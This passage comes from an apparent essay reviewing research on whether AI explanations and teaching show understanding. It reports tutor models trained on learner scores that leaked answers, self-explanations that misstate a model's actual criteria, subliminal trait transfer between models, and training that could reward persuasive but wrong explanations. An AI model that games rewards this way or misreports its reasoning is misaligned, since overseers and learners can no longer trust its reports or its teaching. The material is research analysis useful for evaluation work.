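3. The model's account of carrying does not describe how it reached 95.
4. Therefore, the account is no evidence that the model understands how to add by carrying.

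The third premise is fairly well supported, but the first is false. Someone who guesses "five" and only afterwards follows the midpoint proof can understand the proof as well as anyone, and that understanding can produce their explanation even though it didn't produce their answer. Without the first premise, the second loses its support, because an explanation can be evidence of what the explainer understands now, whatever produced the answer earlier.

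People also misreport how they reached their answers. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often preferred the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had mattered. If misreporting one's own process always showed a lack of understanding, few people would understand anything. A sceptic can accept this and reply that we should trust people's explanations less too, so the comparison alone doesn't show that a model's explanation is evidence of understanding.

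A better reply is that a lesson can be evidence of understanding without describing how the teacher got the answer. Suppose a teacher has to divide 9,702 by 98, notices that 9,702 is 98 short of 9,800, and answers 99. The teacher then shows the class how to get 99 by long division. This lesson can be excellent evidence that the teacher understands long division, especially if it includes good replies to the pupils' questions. Falsely claiming to have used long division would not make the lesson any worse.

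A sceptic may object that the teacher could do the long division if necessary, whereas the model may only be reciting one of the most widely published explanations. This is a fair worry about recitation, and it would remain even if the explanation were faithful. An examiner can investigate it by asking about carrying in base eight, where each place is worth eight times the one to its right. In base eight, 36 + 57 is 115. The ones add up to thirteen, which is one eight and five, so you write 5 and carry 1. A model that can explain why the carry now happens at eight has given evidence that it understands carrying, however it got 95.

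An unfaithful explanation can therefore be evidence that the model understands the method it teaches, as the defender of explanation tests claims. But the sceptic is right that the explanation didn't describe how the model added, so it may not help predict where the model's sums will go wrong. Someone who believed the account of carrying would expect errors of ten mostly in sums that need a carry. But a rough estimate can miss by more than five in any sum, so the model might also give 65 or 85 for 32 + 43, which needs no carry. This hardly matters to someone learning to add, but it matters a good deal to someone who relies on the model's unexplained answers.

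### Predicting a model from what it says about itself

Researchers can also test explanations without looking inside the model. They can measure an explanation's simulatability, which is how much better an observer predicts the model's answers on new inputs after reading it.

An earlier version of the idea resembles a teaching test in which students learn to predict the teacher's own decisions. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) trained student models to imitate a teacher model's decisions, for example about film reviews. The explanations were weights showing which parts of the input mattered, rather than sentences. The students then had to predict the teacher's decisions on unseen examples without explanations. The researchers adjusted the explanations to improve these predictions, and the students imitated the teacher better than students who had learned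 from older kinds of explanation.

The usual measure for explanations in words is a difference in accuracy:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also calculates a normalised gain, which is this gain divided by the largest gain possible (100 per cent minus the accuracy without the explanation). If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, so the normalised gain is 30 per cent.

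Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no judgements and moral dilemmas. In one task, a model read a description of a patient and judged whether the patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in at most two respects, such as age. They made one prediction with only the model's first answer and another with its explanation as well. The new patients came from real datasets, which kept the descriptions medically plausible.

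Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8 per cent, while its explanations produced one of 35.6 per cent. Larger models did better in two of the open model families, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models.

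Some explanations misled the observers. In about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, so the stated principle clearly did not determine them.

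An explanation might help an observer without containing any self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's explanation with one by another family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalised gain from its own explanations | From another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
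| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models were slightly but consistently better than outsiders at explaining their own answers, which suggests that they have some access to their own criteria. But an outsider's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The explanations apparently helped mostly by giving sensible reasons anyone might have for the answer, and a model can write those for an answer that is not its own.

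Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also helped people, using general-knowledge questions and older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3). When the judges were models, explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted well without them. The gain also depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions. The judges could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may reflect greater willingness to answer. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it, which would be surprising if explanations helped mainly by recording how the model reached its answer.

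Self-explanations therefore pass the test on average, by a modest margin and with some bad failures. But simulatability measures what an explanation reveals about the model, not whether the model understands the problem. A model that diagnosed heart disease by a foolish rule, and stated the rule, would score very well. If a model always solved the midpoint problem and its variants, its explanations would hardly improve an observer's predictions, because an observer who knew the mathematics could already predict its answers. An explanation can also raise the observer's accuracy by revealing the answer the observer is supposed to predict, so researchers have to correct for this.

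### Whether stated reasoning causes the answer

A chain of thought seems more likely than an explanation given afterwards to describe how the model got the answer, because the model writes it before the final answer. But the order alone does not show that the reasoning caused the answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a model's internal activity when it answered directly with its activity when it answered after writing out its reasoning. They used features similar to those in the addition study and treated each as a concept. They then removed the concepts that were active in both cases from the direct answer, and measured the effect:

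Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability of the answer after removal

Removing the shared concepts substantially lowered the probability of the answer, especially in the middle and later layers. Removing the same number of random unshared concepts had almost no effect. The direct answer therefore depended on concepts that the reasoning also used. However, the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Some of the concepts that mattered never appeared in the written reasoning.

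This is evidence that an explanation and an answer can draw on the same knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the written reasoning caused the answer. Wang and colleagues included only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the reasoning had not changed the answer. The steps presumably affect the answer more when a model can solve a problem only by writing them out. The five models were also small, with at most nine billion weights.

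The answer may also be fixed while the model is still reasoning. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, cut off chains of thought at various points and let the model continue eight times from each. They counted an answer as recoverable once at least six or seven (depending on the model) of the eight continuations got it right. By this measure, between 52 and 88 per cent of the reasoning came after the answer was recoverable.

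Even when an answer is recoverable from part of the reasoning, the model may still need the rest to reach it. A student who has written the first line of a long division may finish it correctly eight times out of eight and still need the other lines. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 82 per cent of the mathematics problems from scratch, so many answers would have counted as recoverable before it wrote anything.

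Wang and Zhu also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. After a tenth of the reasoning, 70 per cent of the problems were recoverable, but the forced answer was right for only 34 per cent. One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50. All eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50. The model could reach the answer from that point, but evidently could not yet state it.

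Wang and Zhu attribute some of their models' errors to later reasoning that overwrote a correct answer. If that is right, the later reasoning affected the model's final answer, at least in those cases. They also cite studies that detected answers in a model's internal activity before any chain of thought began. Those findings are more direct evidence of an early answer, but the presence of an answer doesn't show that the model later used it.

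### Three tiers of understanding

The addition study shows that a model's internal process can differ from its explanation, but not which internal processes would amount to understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) offer an answer in the spirit of the model-based accounts, on which understanding consists in what a system has inside it. They hold that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it.

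The first tier is conceptual understanding, which a model has when one internal feature connects different signs of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified the feature enough, the model described itself as the bridge.

The second tier is understanding of states of the world, which connects concepts into facts and can track changes. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could tell from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty and, if not, which player's disc was on it. When they changed a disc in this internal representation of the board, the model produced moves that were legal on the changed board.

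The third tier is understanding of principles, in which one compact mechanism replaces a store of separate facts. The main example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. The network was trained on only some of the possible sums, and it soon got all of these right while failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

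The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Each number a becomes a rotation by a/113 of a full turn, and adding two numbers means making one rotation after the other. The network does this with the rule

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching rule for sines. It then scores every possible answer c by how close it comes to undoing the combined rotation:

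score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k is how many times faster a circle turns than the first circle, and the network adds the scores from five such circles. One circle would not be precise enough. For 55 + 71, the circle with k = 1 gives the right answer, 13, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 12 a score of 0.998. A circle with k = 20 would separate these two easily, because it would give 13 a score of 1 and 12 only 0.44. It would also give the wrong answer 30 a score of 0.998, but the first circle gives 30 only 0.59. When the scores from both circles are added, 13 gets 2, 30 gets about 1.58 and 12 gets about 1.44.

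The researchers switched off this circuit at various stages of training, and then switched off everything else instead. They found that the circuit formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums, and that the memorisation faded later.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. It also fits Wilkenfeld's idea of a small kernel that generates the rest. But the understanding is narrow. The network would have to be retrained to work out what would change if the numbers wrapped round at 114. They call this "crystallized" understanding, as opposed to "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle on the spot. If understanding a solution includes being able to work out what would change if the problem changed, the network has at most a partial understanding.

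The network would also fail any teaching test, because it outputs only numbers. Similarly, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, although AlphaZero could not explain them.

### Checking a verdict from teaching

Large models rarely rely on a single circuit. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from word-for-word memory to general principles. They conclude that we cannot tell which kind a model is using even from broad success. As in the study of unbalanced brackets, a model may also have a good mechanism that doesn't determine its answer. One model they describe had a circuit that correctly processed the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements sounded could override it.

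Evidence from inside a model could confirm a good lesson by showing that the idea in the lesson also guides the model's answers. Lindsey and colleagues did a similar test with a geography question. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that features for Texas were active while the model produced this answer, and when they replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. An explanation that went from Dallas to Texas to Austin would have been largely faithful, although the model also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

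For the midpoint problem, researchers could look for features that represent remainders on division by three while the model explains the one-third version, then replace them with features that represent odd and even. If the number of classes in the explanation fell from nine to four and the answer fell from ten to five, the explanation and the answer would depend on the same representation. That would be strong evidence that the model had not just recited the lesson.

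Internal evidence could also weaken the case that a lesson shows understanding. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. An examiner could remove such parts and ask for the lesson again. If the model could no longer explain the solution, the lesson had probably depended on recall, though the model might also have lost an ordinary fact it needed, such as the formula for a midpoint.

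Finding no sign of understanding inside a model would be much weaker evidence than finding one, because current methods miss so much. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still dispute whether models use the features these methods extract. According to Anthropic, understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort in 2025, even for a prompt of only tens of words. A lesson that answers a learner's mistakes is far longer, and the reasoning behind a research-level proof is longer still. The methods also require access to a model's weights, which the developers of most leading models do not release. For now, it is more realistic to study a short answer to a changed problem than a whole lesson, and developers are best placed to do this with their strongest models.

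## How a model could pass without understanding, and the controls

Examiners can rarely look inside the strongest models, so they mostly have to make the test harder to pass without understanding. Each way to pass without understanding lowers the likelihood ratio, because it makes a good result more probable from a model that does not understand. A control is a change to the test that rules out one of these ways. Some controls turn a test of teaching into an ordinary test of problem-solving, which an examiner could give without asking the model to teach.

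### Passing on the answer

The easiest way to raise a learner's score is to give the learner the answer. A learner who is told "five" will get the midpoint problem right the next time without learning anything about even and odd numbers. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a tutor gives away the answer when its reward depends on the learner's score.

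They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor another, Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. The two models exchanged up to 16 messages about a problem, and then the student attempted it several times. The tutor's reward was:

reward = r_sol + λ × (r_ped − 1)

Here r_sol is the share of the student's attempts that were correct. A third model judged twice whether the tutor had given the solution away and twice whether it had been helpful. r_ped was 1 if all four verdicts were favourable and 0 otherwise, so λ is the penalty for a rejected conversation.

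With λ at 0, the judge's decision doesn't affect the score. With λ at 0.5, a rejected conversation after which the student always succeeds scores 0.5, the same as an accepted one after which the student succeeds half the time. With λ at 1.5, the rejected conversation scores −0.5, which is worse than an accepted one after which the student always fails.

The table gives results on 500 problems that were not in the tutors' training data. A judge from a different model family decided whether the tutor had leaked the solution. The last column scores teaching quality using the small judge that Macina and colleagues trained for MathTutorBench. That judge was not used in the reward.

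| Tutor | Student gain (points) | Conversations with a leak | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Judge's approval only, no reward for student success | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

The 10.5 per cent of conversations without a leak could have added at most 10.5 points, so at least 25.7 of the 36.2 points in the second row came from conversations with a leak. With the largest penalty, leaks can explain at most 5.4 of the 21.2 points if the judge caught them all, so most of that smaller gain came from something other than an outright leak.

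Training with λ at 0 more than tripled the student gain but did not make the tutor better at mathematics. The tutor solved 87 per cent of a separate set of problems before training and 86 per cent after. A difference in student gain between two tutors may therefore reflect only how readily each gives answers away.

A judge catches only the leaks it recognises. Tutors with low penalties also gave away parts of the answer, for example by asking the student for 2 + 3, even when instructed not to. Adak and colleagues add that some learners press a tutor for the answer, which a cooperative simulated student never does.

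Transfer questions are a better control because the leaked answer doesn't help with them. If the lesson is about points in the plane and the question is about points in space, a student gets no credit for answering "five". Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested their student only on the problem it had just discussed, and accept that a later test of transfer would measure learning more accurately.

A tutor that can guess the transfer item can leak its answer too. It could tell the learner to raise the divisor to the power of the number of coordinates and add one. The learner would then answer nine for midpoints in space and ten for thirds in the plane without knowing why. The examiner can prevent this by choosing the item after the lesson. For example, the examiner could ask about points on the line where both coordinates are equal, for which the formula still gives five but three points are enough.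 The learner has to answer the question, because putting it to the teacher would test problem-solving instead of teaching.

Researchers can also correct for leakage when they calculate the score. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had an observer predict a model's answer to a question, with and without the model's explanation. The observer also made a prediction from the explanation alone, without the question. If that prediction was right, the explanation counted as leaking. The adjusted score is:

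LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₁ is the rise in the observer's accuracy for the leaking explanations, and LAS₀ is the rise for the others. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 50 to 95 per cent, while the other 20 raise it from 50 to 55. The unadjusted gain is 37 points, but the adjusted score is the average of 45 and 5, which is 25.

The adjustment can change which explanations look best. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, an observer who read one model's explanations predicted its answers 92.3 per cent of the time, while an observer who read people's explanations predicted theirs 90.1 per cent of the time. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the people's scored 14.7.

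To use this measure in a teaching test, an examiner would have to replace the model's own answer, which may be wrong, with the correct one. The adjustment also leaves in some leakage, since the 45 points in the example still count for half. LAS₀ alone would be a purer measure, but it may rest on very few cases. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leaked about 85 per cent of the time on the everyday questions and about 97 per cent on another set. A good explanation usually makes its conclusion obvious. For example, anyone who reads that there are nine classes and that two points must share one can work out the answer "ten" without seeing the question.

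### Students who already know the material

A student model may already know the method and need only a prompt to use it. The words "think about even and odd" could be enough for a model that has read the midpoint proof many times. In *TeachBench*, the student could already solve 87 per cent of the mathematics questions at least once in four tries.

The tutor-training experiment is open to the same objection. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the student and kept only problems that it had solved in 1 to 60 per cent of 64 attempts, so the student had solved every problem at least once before any lesson. This is sensible for training, since a tutor learns little from a student that never succeeds. But it means that a tutor could improve the student's results just by making it more consistent.

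An examiner could instead use only problems that the student fails on every attempt. A student with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail 64 times in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, so 64 straight failures are good evidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent. The examiner could also give some students a lesson of the same length that only tells them to check their work and try again, and count only the gain beyond what those students achieve. Both controls make the teaching test more demanding, because the teacher has to supply something the student lacks.

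These controls cannot show what the student was missing. A student may fail the one-third version 64 times because it never uses remainders, or because it keeps making the same arithmetic error. A lesson that corrects the error would produce a large gain but would be weak evidence that the teacher understands the proof.

Invented subject matter is a stronger control, because it can't have been in any student's training data. Challen and Zilles tested their simulated students on an invented topic, the "Korvath Procedure", which is a method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself. They gave it a fictional inventor, a fictional paper from 2011, and its own components and pass condition.

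In a teaching test on an invented procedure, the examiner would have to give the teacher a description of it, which the teacher could copy to the student. A fair comparison would give another group of students the description alone and count only what the teacher adds. This would still test teaching, but it could not show whether a model understands the midpoint proof or any other solution people care about. The procedure's steps may also have few reasons behind them for a model to understand, since its parts fit together only as well as its inventors made them fit.

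### Shortcuts that work on one simulated student

A tutor that practises on a single student model may learn methods that work only on that model. For example, a certain layout or stock phrase might make the model calculate more carefully without helping a child. Adak and colleagues warn of such shortcuts. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues list their reliance on one student model as a limitation, and they did not measure how much of the gain would have remained with a different student.

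Better evidence that simulated students are unlike real ones comes from *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study used online conversations in which human tutors helped middle-school pupils with mathematics. At each point, a model had to write the pupil's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the pupil wrote.

When told to behave like a student, GPT-4.1 made the same kind of contribution as the pupil, such as giving an answer or asking for information, about half of the time. If the pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one in 2.2 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it replies, did so in 0.9 per cent. Even with a summary of how the pupil behaved in that conversation, GPT-4.1 reproduced the mistake only 18.7 per cent of the time.

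Small models trained on real conversations were more lifelike in some ways. The best of them made the same kind of contribution as the real pupil 68 per cent of the time, and they wrote short replies as pupils do. But none reproduced more than 8.2 per cent of the pupils' mistakes. Even a perfect simulation would miss some, because pupils are partly unpredictable, and Scarlatos and colleagues do not know how high it would score.

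The missing mistakes matter a lot for a teaching test, because a reciter has the most trouble responding to mistakes it didn't expect. A simulated pupil who mostly answers correctly won't ever mistake the four classes for quadrants, so the tutor can get full credit without having to work out what a learner believes.

The control is to compare the results with those of real learners, or at least of student models from several families. A lesson that helps only one student may still be good teaching, since good teaching adapts to the learner. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that a derivation with better content may not be a better lesson for a particular student, who has to be able to use it. To tell adaptation from a shortcut, an examiner could try the lesson on other learners with the same misunderstanding. If it helps them too, it probably addresses the misunderstanding itself.

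A trial with real learners does test teaching, but it doesn't rule out the other ways a model could pass without understanding. Real pupils also benefit from leaked answers, and they may already know the material or learn it elsewhere before the test. Such trials are too slow and expensive to run for every solution a model produces. They are more practical for checking whether simulated students rank a set of teachers in the same order as real ones do. Researchers would have to repeat the check for each kind of test because, as Adak and colleagues note, a simulator that is good enough for ranking the difficulty of questions may be useless for evaluating a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

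### Gains that do not come from the explanation

In some experiments, including the one at Sakana AI, researchers train the student on the teacher's explanations. The student may then learn from features of the explanations that have little to do with the solutions.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model scored 74.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, when trained on full written reasoning, and 6.1 per cent when trained only on the final answers. This gap may overstate how much the content of the reasoning matters, because training on bare answers also teaches a model to answer without working anything out, which would lower its score however much mathematics it knew. A fairer comparison would train the model on written reasoning that is wrong.

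*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained student models on right answers with either correct or incorrect reasoning, using three sets of questions. Students trained on incorrect reasoning did best on one set, and students trained on correct reasoning did best on another. On the third, ordinary training did better than either. Many of the students' right answers came with incorrect reasoning, up to 71.5 per cent of them on one set. A student's right answer after a lesson is therefore poor evidence that the student learned its steps.

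*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) found that student models learned more from all of a teacher's reasoning than from only the reasoning that ended in a correct answer. It cites other work in which wrong final answers did little harm, while shuffling or deleting steps did more harm. Both findings fit the suggestion that the structure of reasoning matters more to a student model than its correctness. But reasoning that ends in a wrong answer may still contain many correct steps, so these results don't show that the content is irrelevant.

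An examiner could find out whether the content matters in a given test by deliberately spoiling it. One group of students would train on real midpoint proofs, and another on proofs of the same length and style that wrongly sort the points by quadrant. If both groups did equally well on transfer items, the gain could not have come from the idea in the proof. This comparison still tests the lesson, although a capable student might notice the mistake and correct it.

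A teacher model can pass on something that its text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists, came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning, and found that the preference did not pass to a student built on a different model.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a skill can pass from one model to another in the same way. They trained a model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then had it respond to unrelated instructions. They removed responses containing words about counting letters or spelling, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on 11,000 of those that remained. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control copy, trained on the original model's responses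 to the same instructions, stayed at 26.6 per cent. When the researchers trained only certain parts of both the letter-counting model and the copy, the copy reached 59.8 per cent.

The student could already count letters to some extent. Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill it lacked completely, predicting the output of a small neural network with random weights. The student did not learn this skill from the teacher's text. It partly learned it when trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word, which are not available to a student that only reads a lesson.

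Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small addition to a model's weights. In its experiments, training all the weights eliminated the effect, and changing the student's standing instructions between training and testing usually weakened it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect when training all the weights of a small model, and also between unrelated models.

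But the effect was much weaker between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues looked at the students whose preference for the chosen animal ended up above that of every control student. The median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but 0.8 points when the two had started from different random weights and seen their training data in a different order.

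The examiner can add three simple controls and still be testing teaching. They can choose a student from an unrelated model family, have the student read the lesson without any training on it, or train another student on the same teacher's lessons about something else. If lessons on French verbs improve the student's work on midpoints as much as lessons on midpoints do, the explanation of the proof contributed nothing.

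A hidden gain is still informative about the teacher, since only the teacher that could count letters passed the skill on. But an examiner could have found out whether the teacher had that skill just by asking it to count letters.

### Lessons learned by heart

When a judge grades the explanation, a model can pass without helping a learner, most obviously by reciting what it has read. That may include both the midpoint proof and a teacher's advice about common confusions. The potemkin experiment suggests that a recited explanation can be weak evidence of understanding, since models that defined a concept correctly often failed to apply it.

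The usual control is an altered problem. Suppose the examiner defines the "blend" of two points as ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (2y₁ + y₂)/3) and asks how many points guarantee that some pair has a blend with whole-number coordinates. The first coordinates must both be even or both be odd, and the second coordinates must leave the same remainder when divided by three. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 classes, so seven points are needed. A model is unlikely to have read this problem, and the remembered formula doesn't help because it allows for only one divisor.

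If the problem is altered, the model has to solve the new version before it can explain the solution. A poor explanation may only mean that the model failed to find the solution, and a good one may add little evidence beyond a correct answer with working. The test then mostly measures ordinary problem-solving.

The examiner can make the task one of teaching again by supplying the answer. The examiner tells the model that the number is seven and asks it to explain why to a learner who expects ten because the last problem with a three in it had nine classes. A good reply would point out that this problem classifies only the second coordinate by its remainder on division by three, and classifies the first as even or odd.

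Using an invented subject is a weaker control than it seems. In the trial by Challen and Zilles, one simulated student had the full description of the invented Korvath Procedure in its instructions, volunteered the details and received the top grade, as intended. A model can therefore pass an explanation test on an invented subject by restating text from its prompt instead of its training data.

To test whether the model can do more than restate the procedure, the examiner would have to ask how a change to it would affect the results, for example which ecosystems would pass if the procedure left out one of its measurements. Questions like this test reasoning whether or not a learner is present.

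### Judges who respond to style

A judge may also reward an explanation for how it sounds. In a 1970s experiment, an actor introduced as Dr Fox gave a lecture with almost no content, and an audience of educators gave it good ratings.

Raters do not judge tutors on charm alone, however. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models replied to pupils' mistakes. Human annotators had marked each reply on whether it identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance and told the pupil what to do next. The models' replies were longer, more polite and harder to read than the experts'.

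Abdulsalam and Aroyehun then compared replies to the same mistake. Replies that pressed the pupil for accuracy and reasoning got higher marks, while more polite replies got lower ones. Replies with a more varied vocabulary also got higher marks, which could reflect a bias or the fact that better replies contain more. The marking scheme may have protected the annotators from this bias, because they judged whether a reply did particular things instead of giving a general impression.

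Raters without such a scheme may do worse. Hase and colleagues asked online workers to rate explanations on a five-point scale. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. The ratings did not correlate well with the change in an observer's accuracy, which is the quantity that the leakage-adjusted score averages.

Many recent tests use a model as the judge, so it matters how well model judges agree with teachers. Scarlatos and colleagues compared a model's labels with those of three people experienced in teaching or tutoring mathematics. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

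| Comparison | Kind of contribution | Correctness | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and teacher, on real pupils' messages | 0.80 | 0.72 | – |
| Automatic measure and teacher, on simulated pupils' messages | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Two teachers | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The models agreed with the teachers on correctness and on mistakes about as well as the teachers agreed with each other. But the judges were labelling pupils' messages, which averaged about four words in the real conversations. Deciding whether a long explanation shows understanding is much harder, and these figures don't show that models can do it. Adak and colleagues report that model judges fail to match human labels on some aspects of teaching. Even high agreement would not prove that models can judge understanding, since a model and a teacher may both favour a confident tone.

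One control is to remove differences in style before judging. An editor, human or machine, could rewrite every explanation in the same plain form and at a similar length, and hide who wrote it. But the editor might quietly correct a mistake or cut the example that made the explanation work. A stricter control is to have the judge check each claim and ignore everything else. This keeps fluent writing from swaying the judge, but it comes close to grading the mathematics instead of the teaching. Length and readability matter to a learner, so a judge who prefers a shorter, clearer explanation is assessing the teaching properly.

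### Training against the judge

These problems get worse when developers use the test to train the model. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. A good explanation may be a fairly reliable sign of understanding in a model that hasn't been trained to produce good explanations. But training on the test rewards anything that raises the grade, including methods that don't require understanding.

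The tutor that leaked the solution in 89.5 per cent of conversations was trained to raise the learner's score. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also trained a tutor on a judge's approval alone, with no reward for the student's success. Its quality score rose from −0.2 to 3.9, while its student gain fell from 11.3 points to 7.6. A different judge, not used in training, gave the quality scores, so the tutor had not merely learned the habits of one judge. But it leaked far fewer solutions than before, which may explain the entire fall in student gain. The result shows that approval and student gain can move in opposite directions, but not that the lessons had become misleading.

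Persuasive but wrong explanations are a more serious danger, and the tutoring experiments did not test for them. They could arise from training on ratings like those the online workers gave. In that study, an explanation counted as leaking if it revealed the model's own answer, right or wrong. If raters prefer such explanations, training on their ratings would probably teach a model to argue firmly for its answer even when it is wrong.

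Developers can penalise a shortcut they know about. Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that helped an observer, and penalised the models for leaking. In one case, leakage fell from 85.6 to 75.2 per cent, but the adjusted score improved significantly in only one of four comparisons. Such a penalty also does nothing about shortcuts nobody has thought of.

Another control is to grade the finished model with a judge that wasn't used in training, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did. This judge may still share a weakness with the training judge, especially if both are language models trained on similar text. Adak and colleagues therefore also recommend human checks and deliberate attacks, and tests with real learners to support any claim about learning.

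The examiner could measure the problem directly by having the trained model defend a false solution, such as the claim that the blend problem has nine classes, and counting how often the judge accepts it. Suppose that the judge accepts 90 per cent of sound explanations, and that training the model raises the judge's acceptance of unsound ones from 10 to 60 per cent. The judge would then be only 1.5 times as likely to accept a sound explanation as an unsound one, down from nine times. The examiner would have to repeat this check after every round of training, because the model may have learned new ways to persuade. Since the check assesses the judge and doesn't change the test, the test still measures explaining.

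A false explanation that sounds convincing is less likely to pass if the test scores a learner's answers to transfer items. A learner who believes the false explanation of the blend problem will answer ten, and the examiner knows that the correct answer is seven. For mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean is stricter still, because persuasive wording doesn't affect it. If someone translates every step of an explanation into Lean's language and Lean accepts the result, the steps are correct. But Lean cannot assess whether the explanation would help anyone see why the proof works, so a test that relies on Lean alone measures only problem-solving.
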